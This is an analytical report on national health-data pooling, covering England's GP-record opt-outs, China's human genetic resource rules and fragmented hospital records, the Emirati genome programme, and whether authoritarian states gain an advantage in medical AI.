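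England has twice tried to copy its GP records into one national database for planning and research. Households were sent a leaflet about the first attempt, care.data, in January 2014. Doctors and privacy groups objected that many people had never seen the leaflet or learned how to refuse, and NHS England postponed the plan within weeks. The government scrapped it in 2016. By then nearly 1.5 million people, or 2.6% of patients, had told their GPs not to pass on their records.

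By contrast, when the health service copied GP records in 2020 for COVID-19 work only, the collection ran without controversy for some years and national opt-outs even fell, according to medConfidential, usually a harsh critic. Family doctors objected later, when researchers used those records to train Foresight.

On 12 May 2021 the government announced the second plan, General Practice Data for Planning and Research, and gave patients until 23 June to opt out. Tazare and colleagues found that 1.34 million people opted out in June alone, raising the opt-out rate from 2.77% to 4.97%. The rate reached 5.39% by November. Ministers postponed the start to September, and in July the health service dropped that date too, with "no new date for implementation", according to the technology news site DIGIT.

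Many of the people who objected may have used the wrong form. According to medConfidential, officials publicised only the national opt-out, and the number of people using it roughly doubled, while the number using the GP opt-out, which would have kept their records in the practice, rose by about a quarter.

The opt-outs of 2021 removed about 2% of patients from research data, while the collapse of the government's plan kept the GP records of all 61 million out of the new database. Lost trust therefore reduced the available data mainly by causing the government to withdraw its plan. The smaller loss from opt-outs has also lasted, with the national rate staying above 5% for five years.

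The NHS opt-out rate has recently begun to rise slightly. *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on a letter of 21 August from the health innovation minister, James Frith. He counted about 60,000 more opt-outs in four months, only 0.1% of the population, and attributed them to increased media interest. Separately, he worried that mistrust of Palantir, the American company whose software runs a new NHS data platform, could make people less willing to share their data. (Frith also wrote that the rate was below 1% before the 2021 plan, which conflicts with the 2.77% that Tazare and colleagues took from NHS statistics.) In Understanding Patient Data's survey, 41% of the people who remembered news about Palantir said it made them more likely to opt out or stay out, while 29% said it did not.

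### What consent costs and what it buys

UK Biobank's recruitment supports the argument that requiring consent leaves a country with less data. It invited 9.2 million people and enrolled half a million. A government that enrolled all 9.2 million by law would have about 92,000 patients with a disease that affects 1% of people, whereas UK Biobank has at most 5,000. Under the earlier assumptions, the R² of a polygenic score for that disease would rise from 0.12 to about 0.42. Sick people would also be included in their true proportion, so researchers wouldn't need to reweight the data. By this argument, a state that can enroll people without their consent has a large advantage, although even China requires written consent, at least on paper, before anyone collects genetic samples.

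Defenders of consent reply that volunteers provide more useful data than people included without their consent, because volunteers return for further tests, let researchers follow them for decades, and tell the truth about drinking, sex or depression. Rocher and Morley add that mistrust is most harmful among minority ethnic groups, who are already among the least willing to share data. Models trained on too little data from those groups work poorly for them, and developers who can't get representative data in Britain will go elsewhere.

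The evidence for the benefits of consent is uneven. The claim that consent makes people willing to be measured is well supported. In UK Biobank, 100,000 participants wore movement sensors and tens of thousands have spent hours in scanners, and a democracy seems unlikely to order healthy people to do either. Long follow-up depends less on consent than its defenders suggest, since Denmark has followed everyone since 1977 without asking them. It is plausible that consent makes records more accurate, because patients who fear where a record will end up have a reason to withhold information, but none of these studies measures how often they do.

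Consent rules therefore limit data collection mainly when researchers need samples, scans and answers from healthy people, which is also where compulsion is least practical. For existing records, an opt-out keeps 90% to 95% of the population, so a state that allowed no objections would gain only the remaining 5% to 10%. By the formula for polygenic scores, making a cohort 10% larger hardly improves accuracy. German researchers similarly argue in *Developing a Data Trust Model (Not Only) for Sleep Research* that research is held back by the lack of a clear procedure that fits into ordinary care and spares researchers the legal negotiations, rather than by patients' reluctance. UK Biobank's experience supports this, since it waited a long time for GP records even though every volunteer had consented.

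Volunteer recruitment can reach more than 5.5% of people. Estonia has enrolled about a fifth of its adults, and FinnGen nearly a tenth of all Finns. Finland's registers cover everybody by law, so a country that copies this system needs consent only for the sample. Researchers can then use the registers to see how people who gave a sample differ from those who didn't.

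## How far China has pooled its health data

The Chinese government owns most of the country's large hospitals, insures nearly everyone and can order companies to hand over data. It therefore has more power to pool health data than any democratic government, but it has used that power unevenly. By late 2026 China had combined insurance claims nationally and built large archives of genetic sequences, though most clinical records remained in the hospitals that created them, and few of the sequences came with a medical history.

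### What the law controls

Chinese genetic data law mainly aims to keep samples and data in the country. It began with interim measures in 1998, which required approval for collecting genetic samples, sending them abroad and sharing them with foreign researchers. Nye and Sun, in *Beijing's Asymmetric Securitization of Genomic Data*, a 2026 article for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, write that strict controls have kept samples and sequences in China for more than a quarter of a century. But 顾, 朱 and colleagues, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, describe the measures in *《人类遗传资源管理条例实施细则（征求意见稿）》亮点快评* as dormant until 2015, when the science ministry published a guide to obtaining approval. The ministry's published penalties also start in 2015, so effective control began around then rather than in 1998. The offenders included hospitals, multinational companies and affiliates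 of BGI, China's best-known genomics company.

In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited. Nye and Sun write that the scandal made the leadership more determined to centralise control. The State Council, China's cabinet, replaced the 1998 measures with full regulations on *human genetic resources*, effective 1 July 2019. The term covers human samples that contain genetic material and the information derived from them, according to 国务院's *中华人民共和国人类遗传资源管理条例* (2019). The regulations cover collecting, storing and using these resources, and sending them abroad. Foreign organisations may not collect or store Chinese genetic resources, and in any joint study the Chinese partner must receive a copy of all the data. Samples that hospitals take to treat patients fall under other laws.

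Three broader laws took effect in 2021. Under the Biosecurity Law, anyone who gives Chinese genetic information to a foreign party must first report it and submit a backup copy, and foreign violators face fines of up to 10 million yuan ($1.4 million). The Data Security Law lets officials designate "important data" and control its export. The Personal Information Protection Law treats medical data as sensitive, so an organisation normally needs a person's separate consent to use it and further consent to pass it to another organisation.

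The consent requirements apply to data shared between two hospitals in the same Chinese city as well as data sent abroad. They don't cover anonymous data and include exceptions for public duties, so they restrict hospitals and companies much more than the state. Still, Senator Young's contrast between American and Chinese privacy law no longer holds for a Chinese start-up that wants hospital records.

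The genetic regulations barely apply to those records. The science ministry's first implementing rules (科技部, *人类遗传资源管理条例实施细则*, 2023) excluded clinical, imaging, protein and metabolic data. The National Health Commission, China's health ministry, took over the system in 2024. Its 2026 draft keeps the exclusion, except for diagnoses attached to a person's genetic data.

None of these laws requires hospitals to contribute to a national pool, but they do give officials a good view of who holds genetic collections. Under the 2026 draft, any organisation that stores samples for research would report every January on what it holds, who has used it and what came of the work. These reports could make a pool easier to build, but the government would still have to collect the data and make the records compatible.

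Border enforcement is imperfect. In 2025, Guangzhou customs officers broke up a ring that had smuggled more than 100,000 blood samples from pregnant women in 23 provincial-level regions out of China, according to Global Times' *China issues revised rules on human genetic resources management to strengthen biosecurity* (2026).

### The revised rules of 11 November 2026

The National Health Commission issued revised implementing rules on human genetic resources on 11 November 2026, effective the same day. People must give informed consent before anyone collects, stores or uses their genetic resources, according to Xinhua's *China issues revised rules on management of human genetic resources* (2026). Foreign individuals and organisations may not collect or store Chinese genetic resources in China or send them abroad. They can do research only with a Chinese institution, and each joint project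 needs the commission's approval. Sending samples out of the country also requires approval and customs clearance.

On 8 May the National Health Commission published draft rules on managing human genetic resources for comment, *人类遗传资源管理条例实施细则（征求意见稿）*. Foreign analysts paid most attention to Article 39, which would require scientists to submit genetic information to the China National Center for Bioinformation, a state repository in Beijing, before disclosing it in papers or at academic conferences. The deposit would count as the prior report that the Biosecurity Law requires.

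The deposit article probably survived in some form, but this is unconfirmed. *新修订《人类遗传资源管理条例实施细则》公布* (李, 2026) lists "simplified procedures" among the contents of chapter 6 of the final rules, and in the draft, the deposit article was the only one in that chapter with such a title. The final version also has 61 articles, one more than the draft, so the commission does not seem to have cut much. But neither 李 nor Xinhua's English report mentions a deposit or the repository, and the commission may have changed who has to make a deposit.

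Nye and Sun read the deposit article as a tightening that would bring more genetic data under state control. The Han Kun lawyers Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *China’s HGR Draft Rules Signal Regulatory Easing*, read the draft as a whole as a loosening. The Chinese version, *重磅！人遗监管释放松绑信号* (顾, 郑 and colleagues, 2026), includes sharing information for academic purposes among the things the draft made easier.

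The lawyers have the better case on this article, because scientists already had to give the state a copy. The earlier procedure, 国家卫生健康委's *中国人类遗传资源信息对外提供或开放使用事先报告范围和程序* (2025), required the Chinese owner of genetic information to report the purpose, the recipient and the risks, submit a backup and obtain a registration number before a foreign party could see it. A single deposit is less work. Nye and Sun have a stronger argument about another change. Partners in an approved joint project could previously exchange data without a separate report if their agreement provided for it. The draft would also require the project's application to name the foreign recipient.

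Neither change would do much to pool data inside China, because a hospital that sequenced 9,000 of its patients and did not share the results with foreigners would not have to deposit them.

Other parts of the draft could help large Chinese studies. Researchers would need the commission's approval to collect samples for a population study only if it covered more than 10,000 people, up from 3,000 under the 2023 rules. A project involving many hospitals could apply after passing ethics review, and the lead hospital would then gather written commitments from the others. The commission would have 20 working days to decide, or 30 at most. A permit body in the European Health Data Space will have up to six months, but its permit obliges a hospital to deliver its data, whereas a Chinese approval only allows a study to go ahead.

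### A hundred petabytes and how many patients

Chinese scientists deposit most of their sequence data in two national repositories. The larger is the Genome Sequence Archive, run by the China National Center for Bioinformation. Nye and Sun report that it grew from 15 petabytes (15 million gigabytes) from about 580 institutions in mid-2022 to more than 100 petabytes from 1,272 institutions by February 2026. BGI operates the other, the China National GeneBank in Shenzhen. When it opened in 2016, it announced capacity for 60 petabytes, including copies of foreign public data. In 2024 it held more than 13 petabytes from over 500 institutions.

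The 100 petabytes in the Genome Sequence Archive represent well under a million people. Laboratories usually read a human genome about 30 times for accuracy, which produces roughly 100 gigabytes of raw data, so 100 petabytes of human genomes alone would cover about a million people, twice as many as UK Biobank has sequenced. But the archive also holds DNA from crops, animals and microbes, as well as experiments on thousands of single cells from one tumour, which can take up as much space as several genomes.

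Medical histories take up very little space. The 151 billion tokens that Waxler and colleagues drew from Epic's records of 118 million American patients would take up about 300 gigabytes at two bytes each, the size of three raw genomes. The Chinese archive is more than 300,000 times as large, but nobody could use it to forecast which patients will return to hospital.

The archive's growth since 2022 is not good evidence that it covers more patients. The number of contributing institutions roughly doubled while the volume of data rose almost sevenfold, so the average institution now has about three times as much data in the archive. Larger experiments would produce this pattern even if the number of people studied stayed the same.

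Researchers who deposit human data typically attach only what their own study needed, such as whether a sample came from a tumour or healthy tissue. They can also restrict access, so that another scientist must apply to the team that produced the data, even if both work in Beijing. Over a thousand institutions have put data in one place, but no developer can automatically train a model on all of it.

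China's largest DNA collection, by number of people, probably belongs to the police. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a Canberra think tank, estimated in 2020 that the police database held more than 100 million profiles. Each profile records the lengths of a few dozen repetitive stretches of DNA, which is enough to tell two people apart but not to calculate a polygenic score. To predict disease, officials would have to sequence the stored samples and link the results to hospital records.

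Puglisi may therefore have been right to tell the Senate in 2021 that China had the world's largest genomic holdings, if she was counting profiles. Published Chinese collections that include both people's sequenced genomes and their medical histories are much smaller than UK Biobank. ChinaMAP, one of the best known, had sequenced 10,588 people in detail by 2020.

### The main cohorts

The table shows how the largest Chinese collections differ in what they know about each person.

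| Collection | People | DNA data | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| National insurance platform | About 1.36 billion (2022) | None | Claims for treatment and medicines |
| Pudong data laboratory, Shanghai | About 6 million (2026) | None reported | 67 medical institutions in one district |
| China Kadoorie Biobank | About 512,000, recruited 2004–2008 | About 100,000 genotyped (2023) | Deaths, disease registers and insurance claims |
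| Youyi Kepler Biobank, Beijing | 297,127 (2025) | None listed | Check-ups and visits at one hospital |
| Prenatal tests reused by BGI | 141,431 (2018) | Less than a tenth of each genome | Mostly facts noted at the test |

The China Kadoorie Biobank is China's closest equivalent to UK Biobank. The University of Oxford and Chinese partners recruited adults aged 30 to 79 in five urban and five rural areas, took blood and have followed them through official registers and insurance claims. By the formula for polygenic scores, a GWAS of the 100,000 genotyped participants would give an R² of about 0.23 for a trait with h² = 0.5, compared with 0.41 for Taiwan's 565,390 participants. Taiwan's data may therefore be a better basis for predicting such traits in Han Chinese patients than data from the mainland's best-documented cohort. Researchers abroad can apply for most of the Kadoorie data, but the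 2019 regulations limit the sharing of genotypes, so they usually have to work with the biobank's own scientists.

Prenatal tests could produce a far larger cohort. These tests read fragments of DNA in a pregnant woman's blood to check the fetus for conditions such as Down's syndrome, and most of the fragments are her own. In 2018 a team led by BGI reused data from the tests of 141,431 Chinese women for a GWAS of traits such as height. Each test covered fewer than 10% of the positions in the woman's genome, so the team had to impute the rest.

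Millions of Chinese women have taken such tests. But the tests became common only in the 2010s, so few of these women are old enough to have developed heart disease or dementia. Researchers would also have to get each woman's later medical records from elsewhere, because BGI sells tests and does not treat patients.

BGI's tests have also raised fears that China is collecting foreign genomes. Nye and Sun cite 2021 Reuters reports that 8.4 million women worldwide had taken BGI's test, which was sold in at least 52 countries, and that the GeneBank stored data from more than 500 women tested abroad. BGI denied providing the data to the Chinese authorities for national security or defence purposes. Nye and Sun acknowledge that nobody knows how much foreign data reaches China this way.

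Hospitals are building newer collections from their own patients' data. *The Youyi Kepler Biobank (YKB)* (Liang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Beijing Friendship Hospital that links people's health check-ups between June 2002 and August 2025 to their later visits. Besides laboratory tests, it includes scans and psychological assessments, which Epic's models lack.

However, only 3.7% of the 297,127 people in the biobank, about 11,000, had a record of a hospital stay. Hospitals across China admitted about 300 million patients in 2023 alone, more than one for every five inhabitants. The people in the biobank were fairly young, with a mean age of 41, and many had joined recently, but that can hardly explain so wide a gap. Chinese patients can choose among hospitals, so many of these people were probably admitted somewhere else, and a model trained on this biobank would treat them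 as having stayed well.

### Why records stay in separate hospitals

The insurance platform avoids this problem because it follows the patient. The National Healthcare Security Administration, which runs public health insurance, completed it in 2022 to replace separate local systems. It covers nearly everyone and records what hospitals and pharmacies billed for. Aratake and colleagues trained their Japanese models on similar data from 2.3 million people, so China has the data for a much larger version. But claims lack test results, scans and doctors' notes, and hospitals sometimes let payment influence which diagnoses they record. The agency built the platform to pay bills and catch fraud, and universities and companies have no general right to train models on it.

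Clinical records are much more scattered. Hospitals bought their software from many suppliers, and provinces and cities built their own platforms to connect them. The National Health Commission reported in 2022 that more than 8,000 public hospitals had joined a regional platform, but that only 17 of the 31 mainland provinces had begun to let hospitals look up electronic medical records from elsewhere in the province. These platforms let a doctor view one patient's record, whereas training a model requires millions of complete records in a common format.

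Hospitals have little reason to share more data. They earn fees from tests and scans, so they lose income when they accept another hospital's results, and portable records make it easier for patients to leave. In late 2024 the government told hospitals to recognise one another's results, first within cities, then within provinces by the end of 2027. It therefore expects hospitals in the same province to take years to routinely accept one another's results for a common list of tests.

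Managers also have reason to fear liability. A serious breach of the Personal Information Protection Law can cost an organisation up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its annual turnover. Under the May draft, the head of any organisation that handles genetic resources would be personally responsible for how it manages them, and officials would more often inspect organisations they had penalised in the previous three years. A hospital director who refuses to share data takes no such risk. English GPs were similarly reluctant to share data when they were legally responsible for their patients' records.

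The most detailed public account of an attempt to overcome these obstacles comes from Shanghai. In August 2025 a state-owned company opened a laboratory to combine public medical data from Pudong, a Shanghai district with about 6 million permanent residents. The laboratory has access to about 4 billion records from 67 medical institutions, according to Yicai Global's *Innovation Lab for Big Scientific Data of Zhangjiang Advances Data Governance* (2026).

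Zhang Jingnan, who runs the company that operates the laboratory, told Yicai that the records lacked parts of patients' histories and treatments because some fields had been cut short during collection, and that data standards were inconsistent. Her staff found these faults only when they tried to run analyses that companies wanted. They reported the faults to the district's data bureau and health commission, which had the hospitals upload the missing records again. After three rounds of correction, the first project passed its security and ethics reviews in February 2026, about six months after the laboratory opened.

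Here the state's authority clearly helped. Officials could tell 67 institutions to send their records again, and within half a year they had. UK Biobank took more than a decade to get legal permission for its volunteers' GP records. But the Chinese authorities had pooled data that nobody could yet use, and they found this out only when someone tried to use it. Other regional platforms may have the same undetected faults.

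Access is also tighter than in Denmark. The laboratory has three zones. Outside researchers can enter the middle one, where they work with simulated data structured like the real records. Only the laboratory's staff may enter the zone with the originals, and they work in pairs and can't take the data out. A company that wants to train a model on real records therefore has to have the staff run the work, or use what the laboratory releases. In September 2026 the laboratory launched a diabetes dataset for research and a collection of text for training language models.

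Foreign companies can take part. The laboratory signed an agreement with the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk in April 2026. In September it signed agreements with a Chinese research centre of the Swiss company Roche and an institute at the Chinese military's main hospital. Thibaut (2026) calls this kind of arrangement "managed openness" in *Balancing openness and control*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The state allows foreign access through channels it supervises and keeps the most sensitive data, especially genomes, under tight control.

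Thibaut also argues that China's ambitions for AI are increasing the pressure to integrate data at home. In November 2025 the National Health Commission and other agencies published a plan to build high-quality medical datasets and secure platforms for sharing them by 2027, and to bring AI assistance to nearly all local clinics by 2030. In May 2026 the science ministry issued guidelines to protect participants in genetic research, according to Xinhua's *China issues ethical guidelines to regulate human genetic data research* (2026). Neither measure removes the rules that make hospitals cautious, and Thibaut notes that developers of medical AI must also satisfy separate AI rules on lawful sources, consent and the quality of training data.

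Zhang, whose company benefits from attracting customers, spoke openly about the caution, asking whether it would be a step backward if people were "too afraid to use it because of security concerns". Her laboratory limits its collaborations to scientific research for now. More than 200 companies have visited, though Yicai names only a handful that have signed agreements. Data authorities from other provinces and cities have approached the laboratory about working together. Covering China's population would take more than 230 districts of Pudong's size, and someone would then have to match the records of patients treated in more than one district.

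## Whether an authoritarian state gains an AI advantage from pooling

Officials in Pudong got 67 institutions to resend their records within six months, so a state that can order institutions to share data can pool it faster than one that has to ask. But faster pooling doesn't necessarily produce better AI. If pooling by command were decisive, the best health models would come from states that can order hospitals to share, scientists in those states would prefer their own country's data to foreign data, and some new drugs would trace back to a national pool.

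### What police data did for Chinese software firms

The best evidence that an authoritarian government can turn its data into an AI advantage comes from surveillance. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) studies Chinese facial-recognition companies that police departments hire to analyse street-camera video, which gives the companies huge numbers of faces to train on. The paper examines whether this work helped them produce software for commercial customers, such as shops that track their visitors, or hindered them by tying up engineers.

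The economists looked only at the 919 firms whose first government contract came from a public-security agency, and split them by how much video that agency could collect. They measured this by the number of high-resolution cameras per person in each prefecture (a city and its surrounding counties) on the date of the contract. Contracts from prefectures above the median counted as data-rich, and the rest as data-scarce. Comparing these firms with firms that had no police contracts would not have isolated the effect of data, because the police probably choose better firms and a contract also brings money, reputation and contacts.

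They then counted the products each firm registered with the government before and after its contract, and compared the change between the 387 firms with data-rich contracts and the other 532. Over three years, firms with data-scarce contracts released about 5.8 more commercial products than their earlier output would suggest, and firms with data-rich contracts released about 7.7 more. The difference of 1.9 products is about 20% of what firms had produced before the contract, with a margin of error from roughly 0.8 to 2.9 products. For firms with data-rich contracts, about three-quarters of the increase therefore came with having any police contract, and a quarter with the richer data.

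Firms that won data-rich contracts were already older, had more capital and had released more software than the other group. But the two groups' output had moved in parallel before the contracts, and the gap remained when the economists allowed for age, funding and earlier output. It also remained when they left out Beijing and Shanghai, or contracts from a firm's home province, where political connections might matter most.

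The count of products doesn't measure how accurate the software was, and camera density is only a stand-in for the data that firms received. Every firm in the study is Chinese. The economists found that state data helped some of them more than others, but only raised the question of whether surveillance states have an advantage over democracies. Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* went further in 2022, reporting that such states "may have an inherent and decisive advantage" in facial recognition.

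### Whether the result carries over to medicine

Beraja and colleagues suggest that government health data could have the same effect. Their example is a contract between Britain's NHS and Amazon, so the mechanism doesn't require an authoritarian government. It depends on whether a company can reuse what it learns from state data in products for other customers. Harvard Magazine quotes Yang as saying that firms can apply one algorithm in several places at once, without choosing between government and commercial work.

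Some of this probably carries over to medicine. A company can't easily collect its own chest X-rays, just as it can't easily collect police video, and it could sell software it developed for one public hospital to many others. But correct answers are unusually easy to get in facial recognition. The police hold identity photographs with names attached, so a developer can quickly check whether the software matched a face to the right person. In medicine, the correct answer is usually a doctor's diagnosis, which may be wrong, late or missing.

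Wrong diagnoses increase the number of people a genetic study needs. Suppose 22% of people with a disease carry a certain variant, compared with 20% of healthy people. If a fifth of the recorded patients do not have the disease, the figure for recorded patients falls to 21.6%, and the difference shrinks from 2 points to 1.6. The errors barely change the random noise, which falls only with the square root of the number of people, so the study needs about 56% more people to detect the variant equally well. If half of the diagnoses are wrong, it needs four times as many. China has roughly four times as many people as the United States, so an error rate of one half would cancel its advantage in numbers if American records were perfect. American records contain errors too, so the comparison depends on which country has the higher error rate.

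Diseases also take years to appear. A model that forecasts heart attacks ten years ahead must be trained on the records of people already followed for ten years, and a government cannot order past records into existence. China's national insurance platform dates only from 2022, so by late 2026 it had about four years of unified claims. Facial-recognition firms, by contrast, could release new products within months.

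Chinese companies may also gain less from patients' data than from police video, because only the Pudong laboratory's staff may handle the original records there. But Beraja and colleagues point out that a firm benefits just as much if it can keep the trained algorithm and not the data, so much depends on whether the laboratory lets companies keep the models they train there.

### Why a large pool can be hard to use

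American officials have often assumed that the country with the most biomedical data will win. Ed You, then head of the FBI's biological countermeasures unit, said in 2015, "Whoever has the largest and most diverse data set is going to win." Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2022) argue in *China's Biomedical Data Hacking Threat* that this assumption leaves out most of the work needed to make the data useful.

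Particle physicists agreed on common standards and concentrated their research in a few shared facilities, so their data fit together from the start. Biomedical data, by contrast, come from thousands of laboratories and hospitals that use different instruments, labels and file formats. A single health-care database can contain more than 100 linked systems, each with its own way of recording things. People have to select, reformat and classify the data before anyone can analyse them, and may introduce mistakes that are invisible in the finished spreadsheet.

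Much of the knowledge needed to interpret the data is also *tacit*, learned through practice and never written down. For instance, a technician may know that one machine's readings were too high for a month, but researchers who receive only the file will assume they are accurate.

American warnings about Chinese data collection often cite the 2015 theft from the insurer Anthem. According to Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the hackers got names, Social Security numbers, addresses and employment details, but no patients' medical information. The theft is therefore less alarming as a source of AI advantage, because nobody could train a model to predict disease on those records.

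Their argument works better against stolen data than against data a government pools at home, because a thief can't ask a hospital what a code meant. Officials in Shanghai could send faulty records back for correction. The two scholars rely mostly on general research about biomedical data. They did not measure how well Chinese scientists use it, and they urge American intelligence agencies to find out. American and European pools have the same problems, so heterogeneity is a reason to discount all large pools, not only China's.

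Authoritarian control could also make data worse if officials report what their superiors want to see. Greenstone, He and colleagues measured this for air pollution in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022). Chinese cities had air-quality targets, and local staff could influence the readings. When the government automated the monitors, recorded levels of PM10, a common measure of dust and soot, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher.

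Patient records may be less distorted, since a hospital usually gains nothing from falsely recording that a patient has diabetes. The risk is greatest where money or a target depends on the entry, as when an insurer pays more for a serious diagnosis or a district has to show that its patients' blood pressure is under control. Laboratory results that pass straight from the machine into the record are harder to alter, and automation also solved this problem for air pollution data. How much these pressures distort Chinese medical records is still an open question.

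### Whose data the models and the scientists use

Epic trained its models on data from hospitals that chose to join a pool, and Delphi-2M was trained on data from British volunteers. Japanese and Taiwanese teams used insurance claims that cover nearly everyone, but Japan and Taiwan are democracies. These examples show that developers can build capable models without an authoritarian government, though not that these models are the best in the world, because the teams tested them on different patients and a Chinese company may have a better one that it has not published.

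The Independent's *Half a million UK GP records to become accessible to researchers* describes a 2025 *Guardian* count, which found that 265 of 1,375 successful applications to use UK Biobank, or 19%, came from China. If Chinese scientists had equally good data at home, fewer of them would probably apply to use British records.

But there are other possible explanations for the same number. Collins, who runs UK Biobank, replied that more than 20,000 researchers in over 60 countries were using its data. Several thousand were in China, and many of those worked with British universities such as Oxford and Edinburgh, so some of the 265 projects are partly British. China also has about a sixth of the world's people and publishes more than a sixth of the world's scientific papers. Given the size of its research community, China would be expected to submit roughly one application in five even if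 its scientists had no special need for foreign data.

Scientists can also use both sources, which worries people who think that data decides the lead. They would read the count as proof that China draws on open foreign data while restricting its own. The count supports that complaint, but it is much harder to reconcile with the claim that China's pools have already made foreign data unnecessary.

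Collins gives an example of what Chinese researchers get from Britain. A Chinese team studied the records of 52,645 UK Biobank participants who did not have dementia at the start, 1,417 of whom developed it over about 14 years. The team had measurements of 1,463 proteins in each person's blood from the start, and found patterns that predicted dementia more than a decade before diagnosis. Pooling ordinary hospital records can't supply such data, because hospitals don't measure 1,463 proteins in healthy people.

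Companies also look abroad because they want foreign customers. Shanghai Aijin Artificial Intelligence makes software for brain scans and supplies the German company Siemens Healthineers. *More Than a Market* (Lucia, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Shuyuan Ling, regards overseas expansion partly as a way to reach more diverse data. British companies at the same event in Shanghai in October 2026 were looking for Chinese hospitals, contract laboratories and investors, and several were looking into running trials there. One firm is slim evidence, but Ling's problem is general, because software trained only on Chinese patients may work less well on everyone else.

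### The Emirati genome programme

The United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies, has collected its citizens' DNA more completely than any country discussed so far. The programme began in Abu Dhabi in 2019 and later spread across the country. By April 2025, 800,000 of about 1 million citizens had contributed (The National, *Personalised medicine a step closer as 800,000 Emiratis contribute to genome programme*, 2025). By July 2026 the programme had sequenced more than 900,000 genomes (Alzaabi, *How 900,000+ genomes can help UAE healthcare turn proactive, precise, personalised*, 2026). In November it reached one million participants (The National, *UAE approves national genomics masterplan to bring personalised medicine to all citizens*, 2026). All of Us and UK Biobank have each sequenced about half a million people.

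The UAE probably has more than a million citizens, so a million participants would not be all of them. In August 2025 M42, the company that runs the programme, told Semafor that it had mapped the genomes of 68% of citizens (Semafor's *UAE adds newborns to major genome project* (2025)). If that was about 800,000 people, the country has nearly 1.2 million citizens, and a million participants are about 85% of them.

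The programme is officially voluntary. People give samples at hospitals and clinics, and parents choose whether to have their newborn's genome sequenced, a test that can detect more than 800 treatable childhood conditions. People in a small monarchy may feel more pressure to accept an invitation from the state than people in Britain feel to accept one from UK Biobank. Even so, the authoritarian state with the most complete collection of genomes built it without openly forcing people to take part.

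For a trait with h² = 0.5, the earlier formula for polygenic scores gives an R² of about 0.45 with a million people, compared with 0.40 with half a million. The gain is modest because returns diminish as cohorts grow. For a disease that affects 1% of people, the programme would include about 10,000 patients, and doubling the cohort from half a million to a million would raise the R² from 0.12 to about 0.19. Both results assume that every genome comes with good medical records, and they use a figure for genetic diversity that suits Europeans. The scores would also work best for Emiratis, who number about a million, and less well for patients elsewhere.

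The programme also has uses that don't depend on leading other countries. Sequencing newborns can find a rare inherited disease in time to treat it, which depends on testing that child, not on the size of the pool. Aletihad, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported in 2026 on a study from the programme which found that a variant can be more common in a population without causing more disease there. A laboratory that relied on foreign data for diagnosis might therefore misjudge a variant that many Emiratis carry. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Emirati Genome Programme* lists a trial to prevent Alzheimer's disease and agreements to bring gene editing into patient care.

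Officials describe the next task as using the data. Mohamed AlAmeri, who directs the genome and biobank division at Abu Dhabi's health department, told Alzaabi that he wanted to connect research with everyday care. On 10 November 2026 the crown prince of Abu Dhabi approved a plan that sets the programme's priorities for 2026 to 2028, according to Emarat Al Youm's *خالد بن محمد بن زايد يعتمد خطة "الجينوم الإماراتي" 2026–2028* (2026). The UAE collected most of its citizens' genomes in seven years, but any advantage in AI would depend on the records that doctors attach to them.

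### What lies behind China's record drug deals

If China's data were producing drugs, foreign companies would presumably be buying them, and they are buying many Chinese drugs. In an *out-licensing* deal, the company that discovered a drug sells another company the right to develop or sell it abroad. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Valencia's *China’s Out-Licensing Deals Bear Fruit in 2025*. The 2026 figures come from Li's *Record Chinese biotech out-licensing meets rising US scrutiny* (2026) and two reports by Xinhua, China's state news agency, the first of which is *China's innovative drugs gain wider global reach, signaling growing recognition* (2026).

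| Period | Total value of deals | Paid upfront | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $51.9 billion (94 deals) | Not given | Valencia |
| 2025 | $135.7 billion (157 deals) | $7.0 billion | Valencia |
| January to June 2026 | About $110 billion | Not given | Li |
| January to mid-September 2026 | Over $120 billion | Over $10 billion | Xinhua |
| January to September 2026 | About $130 billion | Not given | Xinhua |

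Most of this money may never be paid, because the total includes payments due only if a drug passes its trials, wins approval and sells well. Buyers paid about 5% upfront in 2025 and about 8% in 2026, which suggests they were becoming more confident in what they bought. The counts for 2026 may not be exactly comparable, but if they are, Chinese companies signed about $110 billion of deals in the first half of the year and only about $20 billion in the third quarter.

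*From Free Rider to Innovator* (Barwick, Xia and Xia, 2026), the most thorough study of why Chinese drug development took off, credits insurance more than any other cause. Until 2016, China's public insurance mostly covered cheap generic drugs, and patients paid for expensive new ones themselves. The government then began adding new drugs to the national insurance list in return for negotiated price cuts, which averaged 50% to 60%. Sales volumes rose by an average of 350%, and revenue by about 100%. Companies could now expect a large home market for a new drug, so more of them tried to develop one.

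To test this, the three economists compared 332 categories of disease. Trials grew most where the list had added the most drugs. Categories that gained no drugs showed no increase in trials after 2015, which makes a general boom an unlikely explanation. For cancer, the largest field, they divided the growth in trials between 2016 and 2024 among several causes:

| Cause | Share of the growth in cancer trials |
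|---|---|
| Insurance reform | 43% |
| Scientific knowledge and returning talent | 24% |
| Venture capital | 19% |
| Other government policies | Less than 1% |

Barwick and colleagues did not test pooled health data as a cause, so it could account for some of the roughly 13% that remains unexplained. A large role is unlikely, because trials took off in 2016 and 2017, about five years before China completed its national insurance platform. The study explains trials better than it does licensing deals, although the economists found that deals with multinational companies doubled over the same period.

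Researchers disagree about how much regulators contributed to the growth in trials by greatly shortening the wait for permission to start them. Barwick and colleagues estimate that the 2015 reform of trial applications raised the number of trials by only about 8%. Jia, Ma and colleagues (2023) give the reform more credit in *Improving Regulation for Innovation*. They find that it attracted innovative new firms and made the drugs themselves more innovative. Both findings could be right if faster approval changed which companies entered the business more than it changed how many trials they ran.

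Consultants who advise drug companies stress China's speed and low cost. *Beyond Efficiency*, a Boston Consulting Group report by Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026), puts the cost of drug discovery in China at 20% to 30% of the American level. Leading Chinese contract laboratories charge 30% to 50% of what their Western rivals do and take 60% to 70% of the time. Chinese trial sites also enrol patients more than twice as fast as American ones, helped by large hospitals with many patients. This advantage of population size comes from having patients who can join a trial, not from having their records in a database.

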